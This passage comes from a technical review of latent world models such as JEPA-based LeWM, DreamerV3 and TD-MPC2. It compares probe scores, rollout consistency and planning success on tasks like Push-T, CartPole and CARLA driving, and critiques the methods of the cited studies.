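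| Training | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with variance terms | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the dots' positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPA with variance terms located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network did, so training it to predict had made the dot's position harder to read, at least with a linear probe. The contrastive version also did best on the still dot, much as Biza and colleagues' contrastive model was biased toward the objects that never moved.

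Pixel reconstruction did well here, even with the fixed backgrounds, unless they were much brighter than the dot. The images had only 28 × 28 pixels and the latent state had 512 numbers, so the model had plenty of room for both the dot and its surroundings. The experiment shows that pixel training can preserve a small object under easy conditions, but it doesn't show that the same would happen with images of a crowded street.

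### Features that are worth keeping only together

These results suggest that a JEPA keeps whatever is easiest to predict. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that this is true only when features change independently. For example, a traffic light may be unpredictable but still help the model predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop.

They prove that, under idealised training, a JEPA selects the set of features S with the largest

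I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)),

which is the information that the current values of the whole set give about its next values. The competing sets must all fit the fixed capacity that the regulariser imposes on the latent state.

Suppose a traffic light is red or green at random in each frame, and a cyclist rides in the next frame exactly when the light is green now. The light's colour and the cyclist's movement each carry 0 bits of information about their own next value. Together they carry 1 bit about their joint next state, because the current light determines the cyclist's next move. An encoder that ranked features one by one, by how well each predicts itself, would have no reason to keep either of them.

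Suppose the scene also has a background with four equally likely patterns, and the latent state has room for only two bits. If the background never changes within a video, its current pattern gives 2 bits of information about the next one, so the model should keep the background and drop both the light and the cyclist. If the background changes at random in every frame, its current pattern gives 0 bits, so the model should drop it and keep the light and the cyclist. Sobal and colleagues found the same behavior with fixed and changing backgrounds.

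Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small photographs, using a latent state of only three numbers to limit how many features the model could keep. They included a light that changed at random and could determine which photograph would be replaced next. A probe read the light more accurately as its influence on the photographs increased, even though the light itself remained unpredictable. In another test, when they made one pair of photographs easier to predict from each other, the model began to drop a second pair whose behaviour had not changed.

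The theory also explains a result that Levy and colleagues cite from Markus Karmann and colleagues, whose JEPA encoded the score in Pong but suppressed the ball. The score rarely changes from one frame to the next, so it is very easy to predict. Whether a feature counts as slow depends on the time between frames, so a model might keep it at one frame rate and drop it at another. By contrast, a linear probe could read the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly from the pixel-trained models that Zhang tested.

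These experiments support the predicted direction of the effects in very small models. Levy and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how large the effects are in large models trained on natural video.

### What LeWorldModel represents

LeWorldModel, or LeWM, is a compact JEPA world model that uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. Its encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, which turns each frame into 192 numbers. A second transformer, with about 10 million parameters, reads up to three recent latent states and the actions and predicts the next latent state. Both parts learn together from recorded images and actions, without rewards, by minimising

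prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg.

The model has no slow-moving target encoder, and the weight on SIGReg is the only setting that needs much tuning. An earlier JEPA world model, PLDM, used seven loss terms.

Maes and colleagues probed LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM. DINO-WM avoids collapse by using a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. They did this in Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block around a plane, and in OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives the correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value, first for a linear probe and then for a nonlinear one.

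| Quantity | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: agent's position | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.974 / 0.998 |
| Push-T: block's position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Push-T: block's angle | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
| Cube: position of the arm's hand | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Cube: rotation of the hand | 0.828 / 0.917 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.124 / 0.213 |
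| Cube: speed of the joints | 0.763 / 0.852 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.095 / 0.386 |

Even a linear probe can recover positions from LeWM's latent states, but the states contain very little about how the hand is turned. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to draw the model's rollouts, the images showed the cube moving correctly but lost the angle of the hand.

The comparison with DINO-WM gives some reason to doubt that prediction teaches a model what it needs. DINO-WM's encoder was never trained on the robot's movements, yet a probe recovers the hand's rotation from it far better than from the other model. But DINO-WM's latent state has about 200 times as many vectors per image, so the difference may come from that larger size as well as from the encoder's earlier training.

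The joint speeds are a less fair test. LeWM's encoder sees one frame at a time, so it can recover speed only from regularities in the recordings, such as the arm usually moving quickly in certain poses. Probing the predictor, which sees several frames in these tasks, would better test whether the model represents motion.

A high correlation can also make a representation look better than it is. DINO-WM's linear probe for the agent's position has a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888. The other models' results imply that always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1, so the probe's R² would be below zero. Its estimates rise and fall with the true position but have the wrong scale or offset, or include some very large errors.

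Push-T also has the same plain background in every episode. The encoder can't use an unvarying background to satisfy SIGReg, so the background can't displace the agent and block from the representation. In Sobal and colleagues' experiments, backgrounds that were fixed within each episode but differed between episodes did displace the dot. LeWM's good scores on Push-T are therefore little evidence of how well it would work with scenery that differs between episodes.

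Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, found a failure in an even simpler world, with one ball that the agent controls and another that bounces by itself. They trained LeWM with SIGReg, encoded pairs of images and compared the distance between the two latent states with the distance between each ball's two positions. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and −0.0008 for the controlled one.

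The latent states had not collapsed, but their arrangement did not reflect the position of the ball that the agent had to move. Zhu and colleagues call this "physical representation laziness", and cite Joseph and colleagues (2026) for the point that preventing collapse does not guarantee the physical information needed for planning. Their measure uses overall distances rather than a probe, so the controlled ball's position could still be present in a form that hardly affects those distances.

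This result is hard to reconcile with a suggestion by Levy and colleagues. They reason that giving the predictor the agent's actions should favour features the agent can influence, because the actions make those features easier to predict. They had not tested this with real actions. In Zhu and colleagues' world, the model received the actions, but its latent distances followed the other ball. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to train the encoder to make the positions of important objects recoverable. This adds outside information about what matters, which the prediction loss had not provided.

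### Surprise as a test of physics

Researchers can also test a model by showing it an impossible event and checking whether its prediction error rises. Developmental psychologists test infants in a similar way, by measuring whether they look longer at events that violate their expectations. Quentin Garrido and colleagues used this method in 2025 to compare V-JEPA, a JEPA trained on video, with models that predict pixels. They concluded that an understanding of intuitive physics can emerge from self-supervised training on natural videos.

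Maes and colleagues ran a version of the test on LeWM in three environments. In some videos an object suddenly jumped to a random place, and in others it changed colour. The jumps raised LeWM's prediction error significantly in all three environments. The colour changes raised it less, and not by a statistically significant amount. Maes and colleagues interpret this as showing that LeWM is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

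That reading fits the results, but the test depends on the encoder as well as the predictor. If the encoder barely records colour, a colour change hardly alters the latent state and so causes little surprise. The model would then make no prediction about whether objects keep their colour. A probe for colour would distinguish the two explanations. Pixel predictors have a different problem, because their surprise depends on how much of the image changes. A small ball that jumps across the screen changes only two small patches, so its effect may be lost among ordinary prediction errors in the background.

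### What the theory guarantees

In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare pixel and feature prediction mathematically. For a given action, they consider a table whose rows and columns both list every possible observation, and whose entries record how often one observation is followed by another. They prove that training a certain kind of JEPA amounts to approximating a normalised version of this table, using as many components as there are numbers in the latent state.

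The size of each component is given by a singular value σᵢ, and the best model keeps the k largest. What it leaves out is the approximation error,

σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

A larger latent state reduces approximation error but typically increases sample error, which comes from learning with limited data. Cui and colleagues treat input prediction as the extreme case in which the encoder leaves nothing out, so it has no approximation error but the largest sample error. Feature prediction should therefore do better when data are scarce and a few components describe most of what happens, but lose this advantage as data become plentiful.

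The components are ranked by how strongly the present predicts the future, not by how useful they are. If ten backgrounds never change within an episode, each contributes a singular value of 1, the largest possible. A latent state of ten numbers could use all ten to tell the backgrounds apart. Minimising the approximation error therefore does not prevent the failure with fixed backgrounds.

Cui and colleagues also link the training loss to planning. They define regret as how much less likely the model's chosen plan is to reach the goal than the best plan. For one-step plans, they show that regret is at most a constant times the square root of the loss, where the loss is measured by how far the model is from reproducing the table. For plans of T steps, the limit is multiplied by T and the constant changes slightly.

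For their proofs, Cui and colleagues replace SIGReg with a term that is easier to analyse, and assume that the goals are on average equally likely under every action. For plans of several steps, they also assume that the current observation and action fully determine the next observation. They consider this realistic, and it may be true when the observation is a complete physical state, but a camera image is rarely complete. An agent that turns to face an unexplored part of a room cannot predict from its current view what it will see.

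The finite-data version is also too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. As published, it includes a constant that is at least 1 by definition, but regret is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. The analysis is useful for understanding how the errors change with the size of the latent state, but not for predicting how well a particular model will plan.

Other theoretical work studies when a JEPA recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as positions and speeds. Prediction error alone cannot determine how the latent states encode these variables. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if a model predicts perfectly, any reversible linear remapping of its latent states can predict perfectly too, once the predictor changes to match. SIGReg reduces the number of possible remappings by pushing the latent states toward a standard Gaussian distribution,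 which only rotations and reflections preserve among linear remappings.

According to Cui and colleagues, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a JEPA world model with Gaussian regularisation is identifiable, meaning that training determines the underlying variables up to a simple change of coordinates. Cui and colleagues group the proof with earlier results that cover only static data or assume a particular parametric form.

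Any result of this kind has a basic limit. If the latent state is a linear map of the true variables and is Gaussian, the true variables it captures must be Gaussian too. Many real quantities are not Gaussian. An agent's position stops at the walls, a door is open or closed, and an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn. An encoder can transform a bounded position to make it Gaussian, but a linear probe will then recover it less accurately, and equal distances in the room will no longer be equal in the latent state. In a simple two-room world, LeWM plans worse than its rivals even though probes recover the agent's position almost perfectly. Maes and colleagues suspect a related problem there, which is that SIGReg pushes all 192 numbers in the latent state towards a Gaussian although the agent has only two coordinates.

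Even when the true variables are Gaussian, a model can learn a distorted version of them. Rotating each point in a round, two-dimensional Gaussian cloud about the centre, by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, leaves the distribution unchanged but turns straight lines through the centre into spirals. In a fully deterministic world, a sufficiently flexible predictor can predict either version without error, so neither loss term is lower for the straight one. Randomness in the world can make the losses differ, because the same uncertainty about the next state may cause a larger prediction error in a stretched latent space. Cui and colleagues need determinism for planning over several steps, but it therefore makes the true variables harder to recover in the simple form that a planner relying on latent distances needs.

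## Pole balancing and driving: states that can be read but not rolled forward

A cart balancing a pole is a very simple deterministic system. The cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed describe its state completely, and together with the force on the cart, they determine what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used this task, CartPole, to test whether world models that control a system well have also learned how it moves. In their version, the pole starts hanging down, and the agent has to swing it up by moving the cart. They added two similar tasks: Pendulum, where a motor swings up a single rod, and Reacher, where a two-link arm has to touch a target.

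They tested three kinds of model that learn from different signals. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) trains DreamerV3 to reconstruct its input and to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. TD-MPC2 has no image decoder. According to *TD-MPC2* (2023), it learns to predict the encoder's next latent state, the reward and the value, which is the total reward still to come. DreamerV3 trains a policy on imagined rollouts, whereas TD-MPC2 uses its model to search for actions. Because of this difference, *VIGOR* (2026) tried one training method on both. The third model is LeWM, a reward-free JEPA built by Maes and colleagues. A planner uses it only after training.

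### A definition of a faithful model

Let T be the world's true step, which turns a state s and an action a into the next state. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state s, and let f be the predictor, as before. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if

f(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a, and

r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′.

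The first condition requires that encoding the world after a true step gives the same result as encoding it before the step and then predicting the next latent state. The second requires that distinct world states have distinct latent states.

If a ball at position 3 rolls at a constant speed of 2, an encoder that doubles both numbers gives (6, 4). One step later the ball is at position 5 and the encoder gives (10, 4), so a faithful predictor must turn (6, 4) into (10, 4). A collapsed encoder gives every state the same code, which makes the next code predictable but leaves no way to recover the ball's position and speed. An encoder that records only the position fails at both prediction and recovery, because it discards the speed, which is needed to predict the next position.

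A JEPA's prediction loss measures how badly the model violates the first condition over one step. To measure violations over many steps, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency, or LRC, which is their R² between predicted and inferred latent states. If a rollout of H recorded actions ends at ẑ, and the encoder infers z from the real observations, then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖².

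The sums run over 1,000 test episodes, and z̄ is the average of z. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon, but a model that has discarded information can also score highly. They therefore pair LRC with a nonlinear probe for the true positions and velocities. They report the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than the control.

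### Breaking a perfect simulator

Before testing trained models, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a CartPole planner the simulator itself as its world model, then added noise in one place at a time.

When they left the encoding perfect and added noise to each predicted step, the probes' R² stayed at 1 at every noise level, while LRC and reward fell together. The probes read the encoded state, which the noise didn't affect, so no probe of this kind can detect a bad predictor.

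When they instead kept the simulation exact and added noise to the encoding, LRC collapsed, because small initial errors grew over the 30-step rollout. Probe scores stayed high, and the reward could stay high too, probably because the planner received a new state estimate at every decision. A low LRC can therefore make a model look less useful for control than it is.

### Good control with poor rollouts, and the reverse

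The table gives the CartPole results for the trained models. The first number in each cell is the LRC over 10 steps, and the second is the probe's error for velocities, both in per cent.

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8 / 9.5 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9 / 8.1 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
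| One image at a time | – | 27.7 / 130.6 | 79.4 / 130.4 |
| One image and true velocities | – | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

"Images" means three frames for TD-MPC2 and LeWM, while DreamerV3 reads one frame at a time and keeps earlier ones in its recurrent memory.

TD-MPC2 forecasts its own latent states poorly from images even over 10 steps (0.2 seconds of simulated time), yet it controls the pole well. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports an average score of 894 out of 1,000 for TD-MPC2 trained on images and 899 for DreamerV3. By contrast, LeWM has an LRC of 96.7% but scored only 151 in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's test.

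LeWM's accuracy over 0.2 seconds doesn't help much with a swing-up that takes far longer. It also has no policy or value network, so its planner relies entirely on the rollouts. In the agents trained on reward, those networks may make up for an inaccurate model. LeWM's planner even had outside help from a decoder that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had trained on the simulator's true states. They used it to convert each predicted latent state into physical coordinates because scoring plans by latent distance to the goal worked worse.

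The LRC comparison between the models is not entirely fair. The test episodes consist of random actions, and half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned mostly from situations they reached as their own behaviour improved, so some of their errors may come from unfamiliar states.

Schmidt and colleagues found that such differences can matter a lot. They tested two copies of LeWM on Reacher, the first trained on its original dataset and the second on their own recordings. On test episodes from their recordings, the first copy had an LRC of 0.0% at one second and the second had 95.2%. But in the original study's planning test, the first copy reached 81.6% of the goals and the second only 14.7%. They suggest that the second copy predicts well after random actions but badly after the unusual action sequences that a planner tries. They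 did not test this explanation, but the reversal itself shows that a high LRC on one set of recordings doesn't guarantee accurate rollouts elsewhere.

### The missing velocities

Across the three tasks, the probes recovered positions with errors of 0% to 7% in most conditions, whether the model was trained on images or true states. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were consistently larger for models trained on images.

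To test whether missing velocities explained the poor rollouts, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models whose encoders received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images. During a rollout, the predictor received no further velocities and had to predict them itself. TD-MPC2's LRC over 10 steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, so missing velocities explain much of its poor performance over short horizons. LeWM's rose from 96.7% to 99.6%.

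DreamerV3 did not benefit, as its LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9% and its velocity error hardly changed. This suggests that the velocities never properly entered its latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that DreamerV3 received the velocities when it updated its state from an observation but not when it predicted the next state without one, and that this may have created a mismatch. For DreamerV3, the experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether missing velocities were the problem.

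The single-image version of LeWM shows more clearly that a model can predict well without representing the world well. Its velocity error is 130%, worse than the control probe's, so velocity can't be read from its latent state. Yet its LRC over 10 steps (0.2 seconds) is 79.4%, presumably because little changes in that time and the predictor doesn't have to predict velocities that the latent state leaves out.

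Better rollouts barely changed the rewards. With velocities added, LeWM's score rose from 151 to 178. TD-MPC2, given one image and the velocities, scored 865 although its LRC had fallen to 5.0% by 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead. At that point, its forecasts were hardly better than always predicting the average latent state.

### The same facts in a harder code

Pixels also depend on positions in a complicated, nonlinear way. To isolate this difficulty, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new models on CartPole's true state, including velocities, after applying up to three layers of their reversible scrambling.

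LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three, and its LRC fell along with its reward. It also failed with ordinary images. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer, above 1.5% with two, and slightly above 1% with ordinary images. By that measure alone, all three representations would look excellent. The input contained the necessary information in each case, so LeWM must have had trouble learning to turn it into a state that the predictor could roll forward.

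The failures may have come from errors in velocity rather than position. The velocities also became harder to read as scrambling increased, and with two layers their error was comparable to that of the image model with supplied velocities, which failed too.

### Does no model solve its task faithfully?

One model in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's results comes very close to solving its task "by actually faithfully modeling the dynamics", though their abstract states that none of the models they studied does so. LeWM trained on true states had an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps, a velocity error of 0.7% and a score of 757, and they count scores above 700 as high. LeWM has no reward-trained policy, so its success has to come from its rollouts and the planner.

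If the abstract refers to LeWM as published, which accepts only images, then its claim is about learning from images, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider should have limited it to that. That reading is defensible, because they built the true-state version themselves, and an encoder that receives the right variables has most of its work done already. They are more careful in their discussion, where they present the results as controlled counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. They tested three simple deterministic tasks and leave open what happens in worlds with randomness, hidden parts or many more variables.

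The true-state models also show that more accurate rollouts don't necessarily mean better control. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 scored higher than LeWM, at 871 and 878, and had LRCs of 81.9% and 83.4% at 30 steps.

Schmidt and colleagues have since obtained accurate rollouts and good control together from images. Their method, world2vec, trains the model on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of one, so that errors which build up over time raise the loss. The predictor f also outputs the latent state's rate of change:

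ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δt × f(zₜ, aₜ),

where Δt is the length of a step. They made one version with SIGReg and one with a contrastive term to prevent collapse. Averaged over the three tasks, LRC at one second was 96.1% and 97.7%. Without any reward during training, the contrastive version scored 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher. Planning with a nearly faithful model learned from images is therefore possible, at least on these two tasks.

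CartPole remained unsolved, with scores of 221 and 232, possibly because of the representation. As Schmidt and colleagues lengthened the SIGReg version's training rollouts from 1 step to 40, its LRC at one second rose from 0.0% to 88.9%, but the R² of a nonlinear probe for the true state stayed between 0.38 and 0.39. The model became much better at predicting its own latent states, but those states did not become more informative about the cart and pole.

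The contrastive version's probe R² rose from 0.64 with one-step training to 0.87 with 20 steps, then dropped to 0.80 with 40 steps, while its LRC kept rising.

Since a model can score well on LRC by having little to predict, Schmidt and colleagues added a retrieval test. From more than 500 candidates, they pick the observation whose latent state is closest to the forecast, and count how often it is the one that really followed. The contrastive version found the right observation in only 39.0% of CartPole cases, although its LRC was 97.7%. The test is demanding because the candidates include other frames from the same recording, and neighbouring frames look almost alike. Still, a model with an R² close to 1 can evidently make errors that confuse one moment with the next.

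### Nudging the pendulum

A model might also produce good rollouts by replaying familiar trajectories. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked for this with TD-MPC2 on Pendulum. They trained 35 models, five for each of seven settings, and compared them with a memoriser that finds the most similar stored observation and repeats what followed it.

Their score compares the shapes of the predicted and true paths while allowing differences in timing. A perfect path scores 1, and a forecast that nothing will move scores 0. At 10 steps, TD-MPC2 with its standard settings scored 0.58 and the memoriser 0.28, and TD-MPC2 did significantly better in six of the seven settings. At 25 steps, it was not significantly better than the forecast of no movement in any setting. For comparison, a simulator with heavily distorted gravity, damping and motor strength scored 0.59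 at 10 steps.

Next, they edited the latent state to represent a different pendulum state and compared the resulting change in the model's forecast with the change in the simulator. A model whose forecast did not respond at all would have a relative error of 1. Across all settings, the average error ranged from 1.29 to 1.61 at 10 steps and from 1.73 to 2.27 at 25 steps. In Othello, by contrast, similar edits produced the right changes in the predicted moves.

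The comparison disadvantages TD-MPC2 because Francisco and colleagues took their edits from states with higher speeds than its training data contained. The failure may therefore be limited to unfamiliar speeds. An edit that moved the pendulum from one familiar state to another would better test whether TD-MPC2 had only memorised its training trajectories. Francisco and colleagues also used a linear map to translate latent states into observations, and acknowledge that the model may encode the dynamics nonlinearly.

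### An obstacle that fades in imagination

In all these experiments, a probe reads latent states that the encoder infers from real observations, but a planner chooses between imagined states. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, applied the same probe to both kinds of state in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their world model has the same type of recurrent state as DreamerV3 and was trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving. The probe detects whether there is an obstacle ahead.

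Kwon and colleagues scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen state with an obstacle than to one without. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They used 100 driving sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They probed the observed state at the moment of the encounter, then rolled the model forward from that state with the agent's planned actions.

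| State | AUC |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.851 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.788 |
| After 5 | 0.768 |
| After 10 | 0.742 |
| After 15 | 0.707 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictor, not the encoder, is the main bottleneck. That is plausible, but they trained the probe only on observed states, and imagined states may encode an obstacle differently. Nearly half of the drop in AUC happens at the first step, as we would expect if the probe were poorly matched to imagined states in general. They reply that a fixed mismatch would not make the AUC keep falling, but the mismatch could also grow with each step. They agree that the clean test is to retrain the probe on imagined states.

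The car also moves during the rollout, so the obstacle may be closer or out of view 15 steps later. The best reference would be the encoder's state for the real scene at that later step, as in LRC, rather than its state at the start. The AUC of 0.851 is weak evidence of what a model learns from prediction alone, because Kwon and colleagues trained the obstacle detector together with the world model.

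The planner's measure of uncertainty didn't help. The model makes five separate predictions of each next state, and strong disagreement between them is supposed to signal that the situation is unfamiliar. Disagreement was no higher when there was an obstacle, with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. If all five predictors lose the obstacle in the same way, they will agree, and the planner will get no warning.

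The agent avoided all 28 obstacles when it was given their true coordinates and none when it wasn't. But Kwon and colleagues had removed six mechanisms at once in the second case, including the planner's penalty for staying on course towards an obstacle, so the failure can't be attributed to fading imagined states alone. In one later version, the planner's scoring rule correctly ranked observed states without obstacles above those with them, and the agent still avoided none. This result better fits their explanation that the imagined states fade, although the study covers only one trained model, three highway routes and obstacles that never move.

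*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) reports a more favourable result in the same simulator, using a model that predicts latent features. Each latent state covers two consecutive frames to capture the speed of the surrounding traffic. A hazard probe did better on the rolled-out states than on the starting state at every horizon. The rollouts closed 49% to 78% of the gap in probe performance between the starting state and the encoder's state for the real later scene. The model therefore retained or inferred much, but not all, of what a driver would need to know about coming hazards.

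## Pushing a block to a goal: prediction error, probe scores and planning success compared

On CartPole, TD-MPC2 controlled the pole well even though its rollouts were poor, while LeWM controlled it badly despite good short rollouts. Researchers had already found a similarly weak link between prediction and control in agents that receive the true state and so have nothing to encode. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch. The model learns to give the recorded next states a high likelihood, and its training doesn't use the reward that the controller tries to earn.

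Across 1,000 trained models of CartPole and 2,400 of the half cheetah, a simulated running robot, controllers tended to earn more reward when their model gave expert trajectories a higher likelihood. This trend did not hold when the test data covered the whole range of states.

Lambert and colleagues also started with a CartPole model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. Because they were looking for a bad model, the result shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research often found no correlation between a model's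 accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it.

A latent world model can also fail because its encoder loses information the task needs, or keeps it in a form the planner can't use. Several 2026 studies of LeWM measured prediction error, probe scores and planning success on the same tasks, mainly Push-T.

### Distance to the goal as a cost

In Push-T, the agent has to push the T-shaped block until the scene matches a goal image. The usual test takes the start and the goal from one recorded demonstration, about 25 actions apart, and gives the agent 50 actions. Maes and colleagues score each candidate plan by the squared distance

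C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,

where ẑ_H is the latent state that the model predicts at the end of the plan and z_g is the encoder's latent state for the goal image.

The planner compares 300 sequences of 25 actions at a time and refines its search around the 30 with the lowest cost, up to 30 times on Push-T. It then carries out all 25 actions before planning again, so it plans only twice in a test. Because it always keeps the 30 lowest-cost plans, only the order of the costs matters, and that order is the planner's only information about the task.

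### Five more epochs of training

Cheung and He tested whether better one-step prediction leads to better planning. They took the trained copies of LeWM that its developers released and trained them for five more epochs, or passes through the data, saving a checkpoint after each. They did this three times per task with different random seeds.

They measured one-step error with their frozen decoder, which separates the error already in the encoding from the error the predictor adds. The errors below are for the released models, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores about 1.

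| Task | Error in the encoding | Total error after one predicted step | Share added by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.0026 | 0.0033 | 22% |
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.0102 | 99.7% |
| Cube | 0.2442 | 0.2449 | 0.3% |

Almost all the error in TwoRoom, where a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway, comes from the predictor. In Cube, the robot-arm task, the error comes almost entirely from the encoding or from how the decoder reads it, since a perfect predictor would have scored 0.2442 instead of 0.2449. Cheung and He note that the Cube model does worse than assuming that everything keeps its current velocity, and they blame the predictor, but that comparison can't show that the predictor is bad.

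On Push-T, the extra training gave these results, averaged over the three training runs.

| Extra epochs | Total one-step error | Success, all tests | Success where training data are sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

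The first extra epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next four epochs, the error fell another 11%, declining in every training run, while success hardly changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the starting model changes the correlation to −0.88, but that figure depends entirely on the changes during the first extra epoch.

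Cheung and He checked whether success stopped rising only because it was already near its maximum. They divided the workspace into a grid of 64 cells and counted how often the block appeared in each cell in the training data. The released model succeeded in every test that started with the block in a well-covered area, but in only 80% of those that started in a sparse one. Success in the sparse areas also stopped rising after the first epoch, even though it had plenty of room to improve.

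The flat stretch is weaker evidence than the correlation of −0.010 suggests. The error fell by 0.00107 in the first epoch and by only 0.00026 in the next four. If success had kept rising at the same rate relative to the fall in error, it would have gained only about one more point. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't resolve differences smaller than 4 to 7 points, and averaging over three training runs and three planning seeds doesn't lower that threshold enough to detect a one-point gain. A steady relationship between error and success could therefore still exist, but the result does show that prediction error didn't help in choosing among those fifteen checkpoints.

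TwoRoom is a better test because the error changed much more. Continued training cut the error by 93%, while the success rate changed by −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The released model had succeeded in 82% to 88% of tests, so it also had room to improve.

### How much success varies by chance

Those ranges come from running one unchanged model with different planning seeds. The released model scored between 84% and 96% on Push-T and between 58% and 84% on Cube. The 26-point spread on Cube is more than five times the largest training effect Cheung and He found on any task. They point out that papers in this area often report a single run, so two equally good models could appear to differ by ten points or more. They used the same seeds for every model they compared, which removes some of this noise.

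The control group matters just as much. Half of the retrained models had an extra loss that rewarded the encoder for making the physical state easy to decode, while the controls simply trained for longer. On TwoRoom, prediction error fell by 91.8% with the extra loss and by 93.1% without it. Without the controls, the improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of the extra loss.

### The same probe scores, very different success

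In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) made the complementary comparison, between models whose representations score nearly the same on probes. They trained LeWM on Push-T with different additional losses, then planned with each model in the same way.

The first addition is inverse dynamics. A small network receives the latent states before and after an action and has to work out which action the agent took:

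L = ‖g(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²,

where g is the small network. The second addition is similar, but its network receives the current latent state and the latent state of a later goal, and has to name the actions that the demonstrator took next. DA-LeWM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses both. Another variant, "all heads", also predicts stand-ins for reward and value, which Wang and colleagues admit were computed from the wrong coordinates. They discard the small networks after training, so these can affect planning only through the encoder and predictor.

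| Model | State probe, R² | Action probe, R² | Goal-action probe, R² | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| All heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.412 | 92.7% |
| LeWM without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.031 | 2.0% |

The last model, whose latent states have collapsed, is easily distinguished with linear probes from the four working models. Among those four, no probe score differs by more than 0.03, while planning success ranges from 49.3% to 92.7%. Someone choosing among them by probe score would have had no reason to expect such a large difference in success.

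### Do the model and the world rank plans alike?

Wang and colleagues looked for the difference in the order of the plans. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they drew 64 random action sequences and scored each one twice. The first score is the planner's latent distance to the goal. For the second, they ran the actions in the simulator and measured how far the true final state was from the true goal state. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings,

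ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

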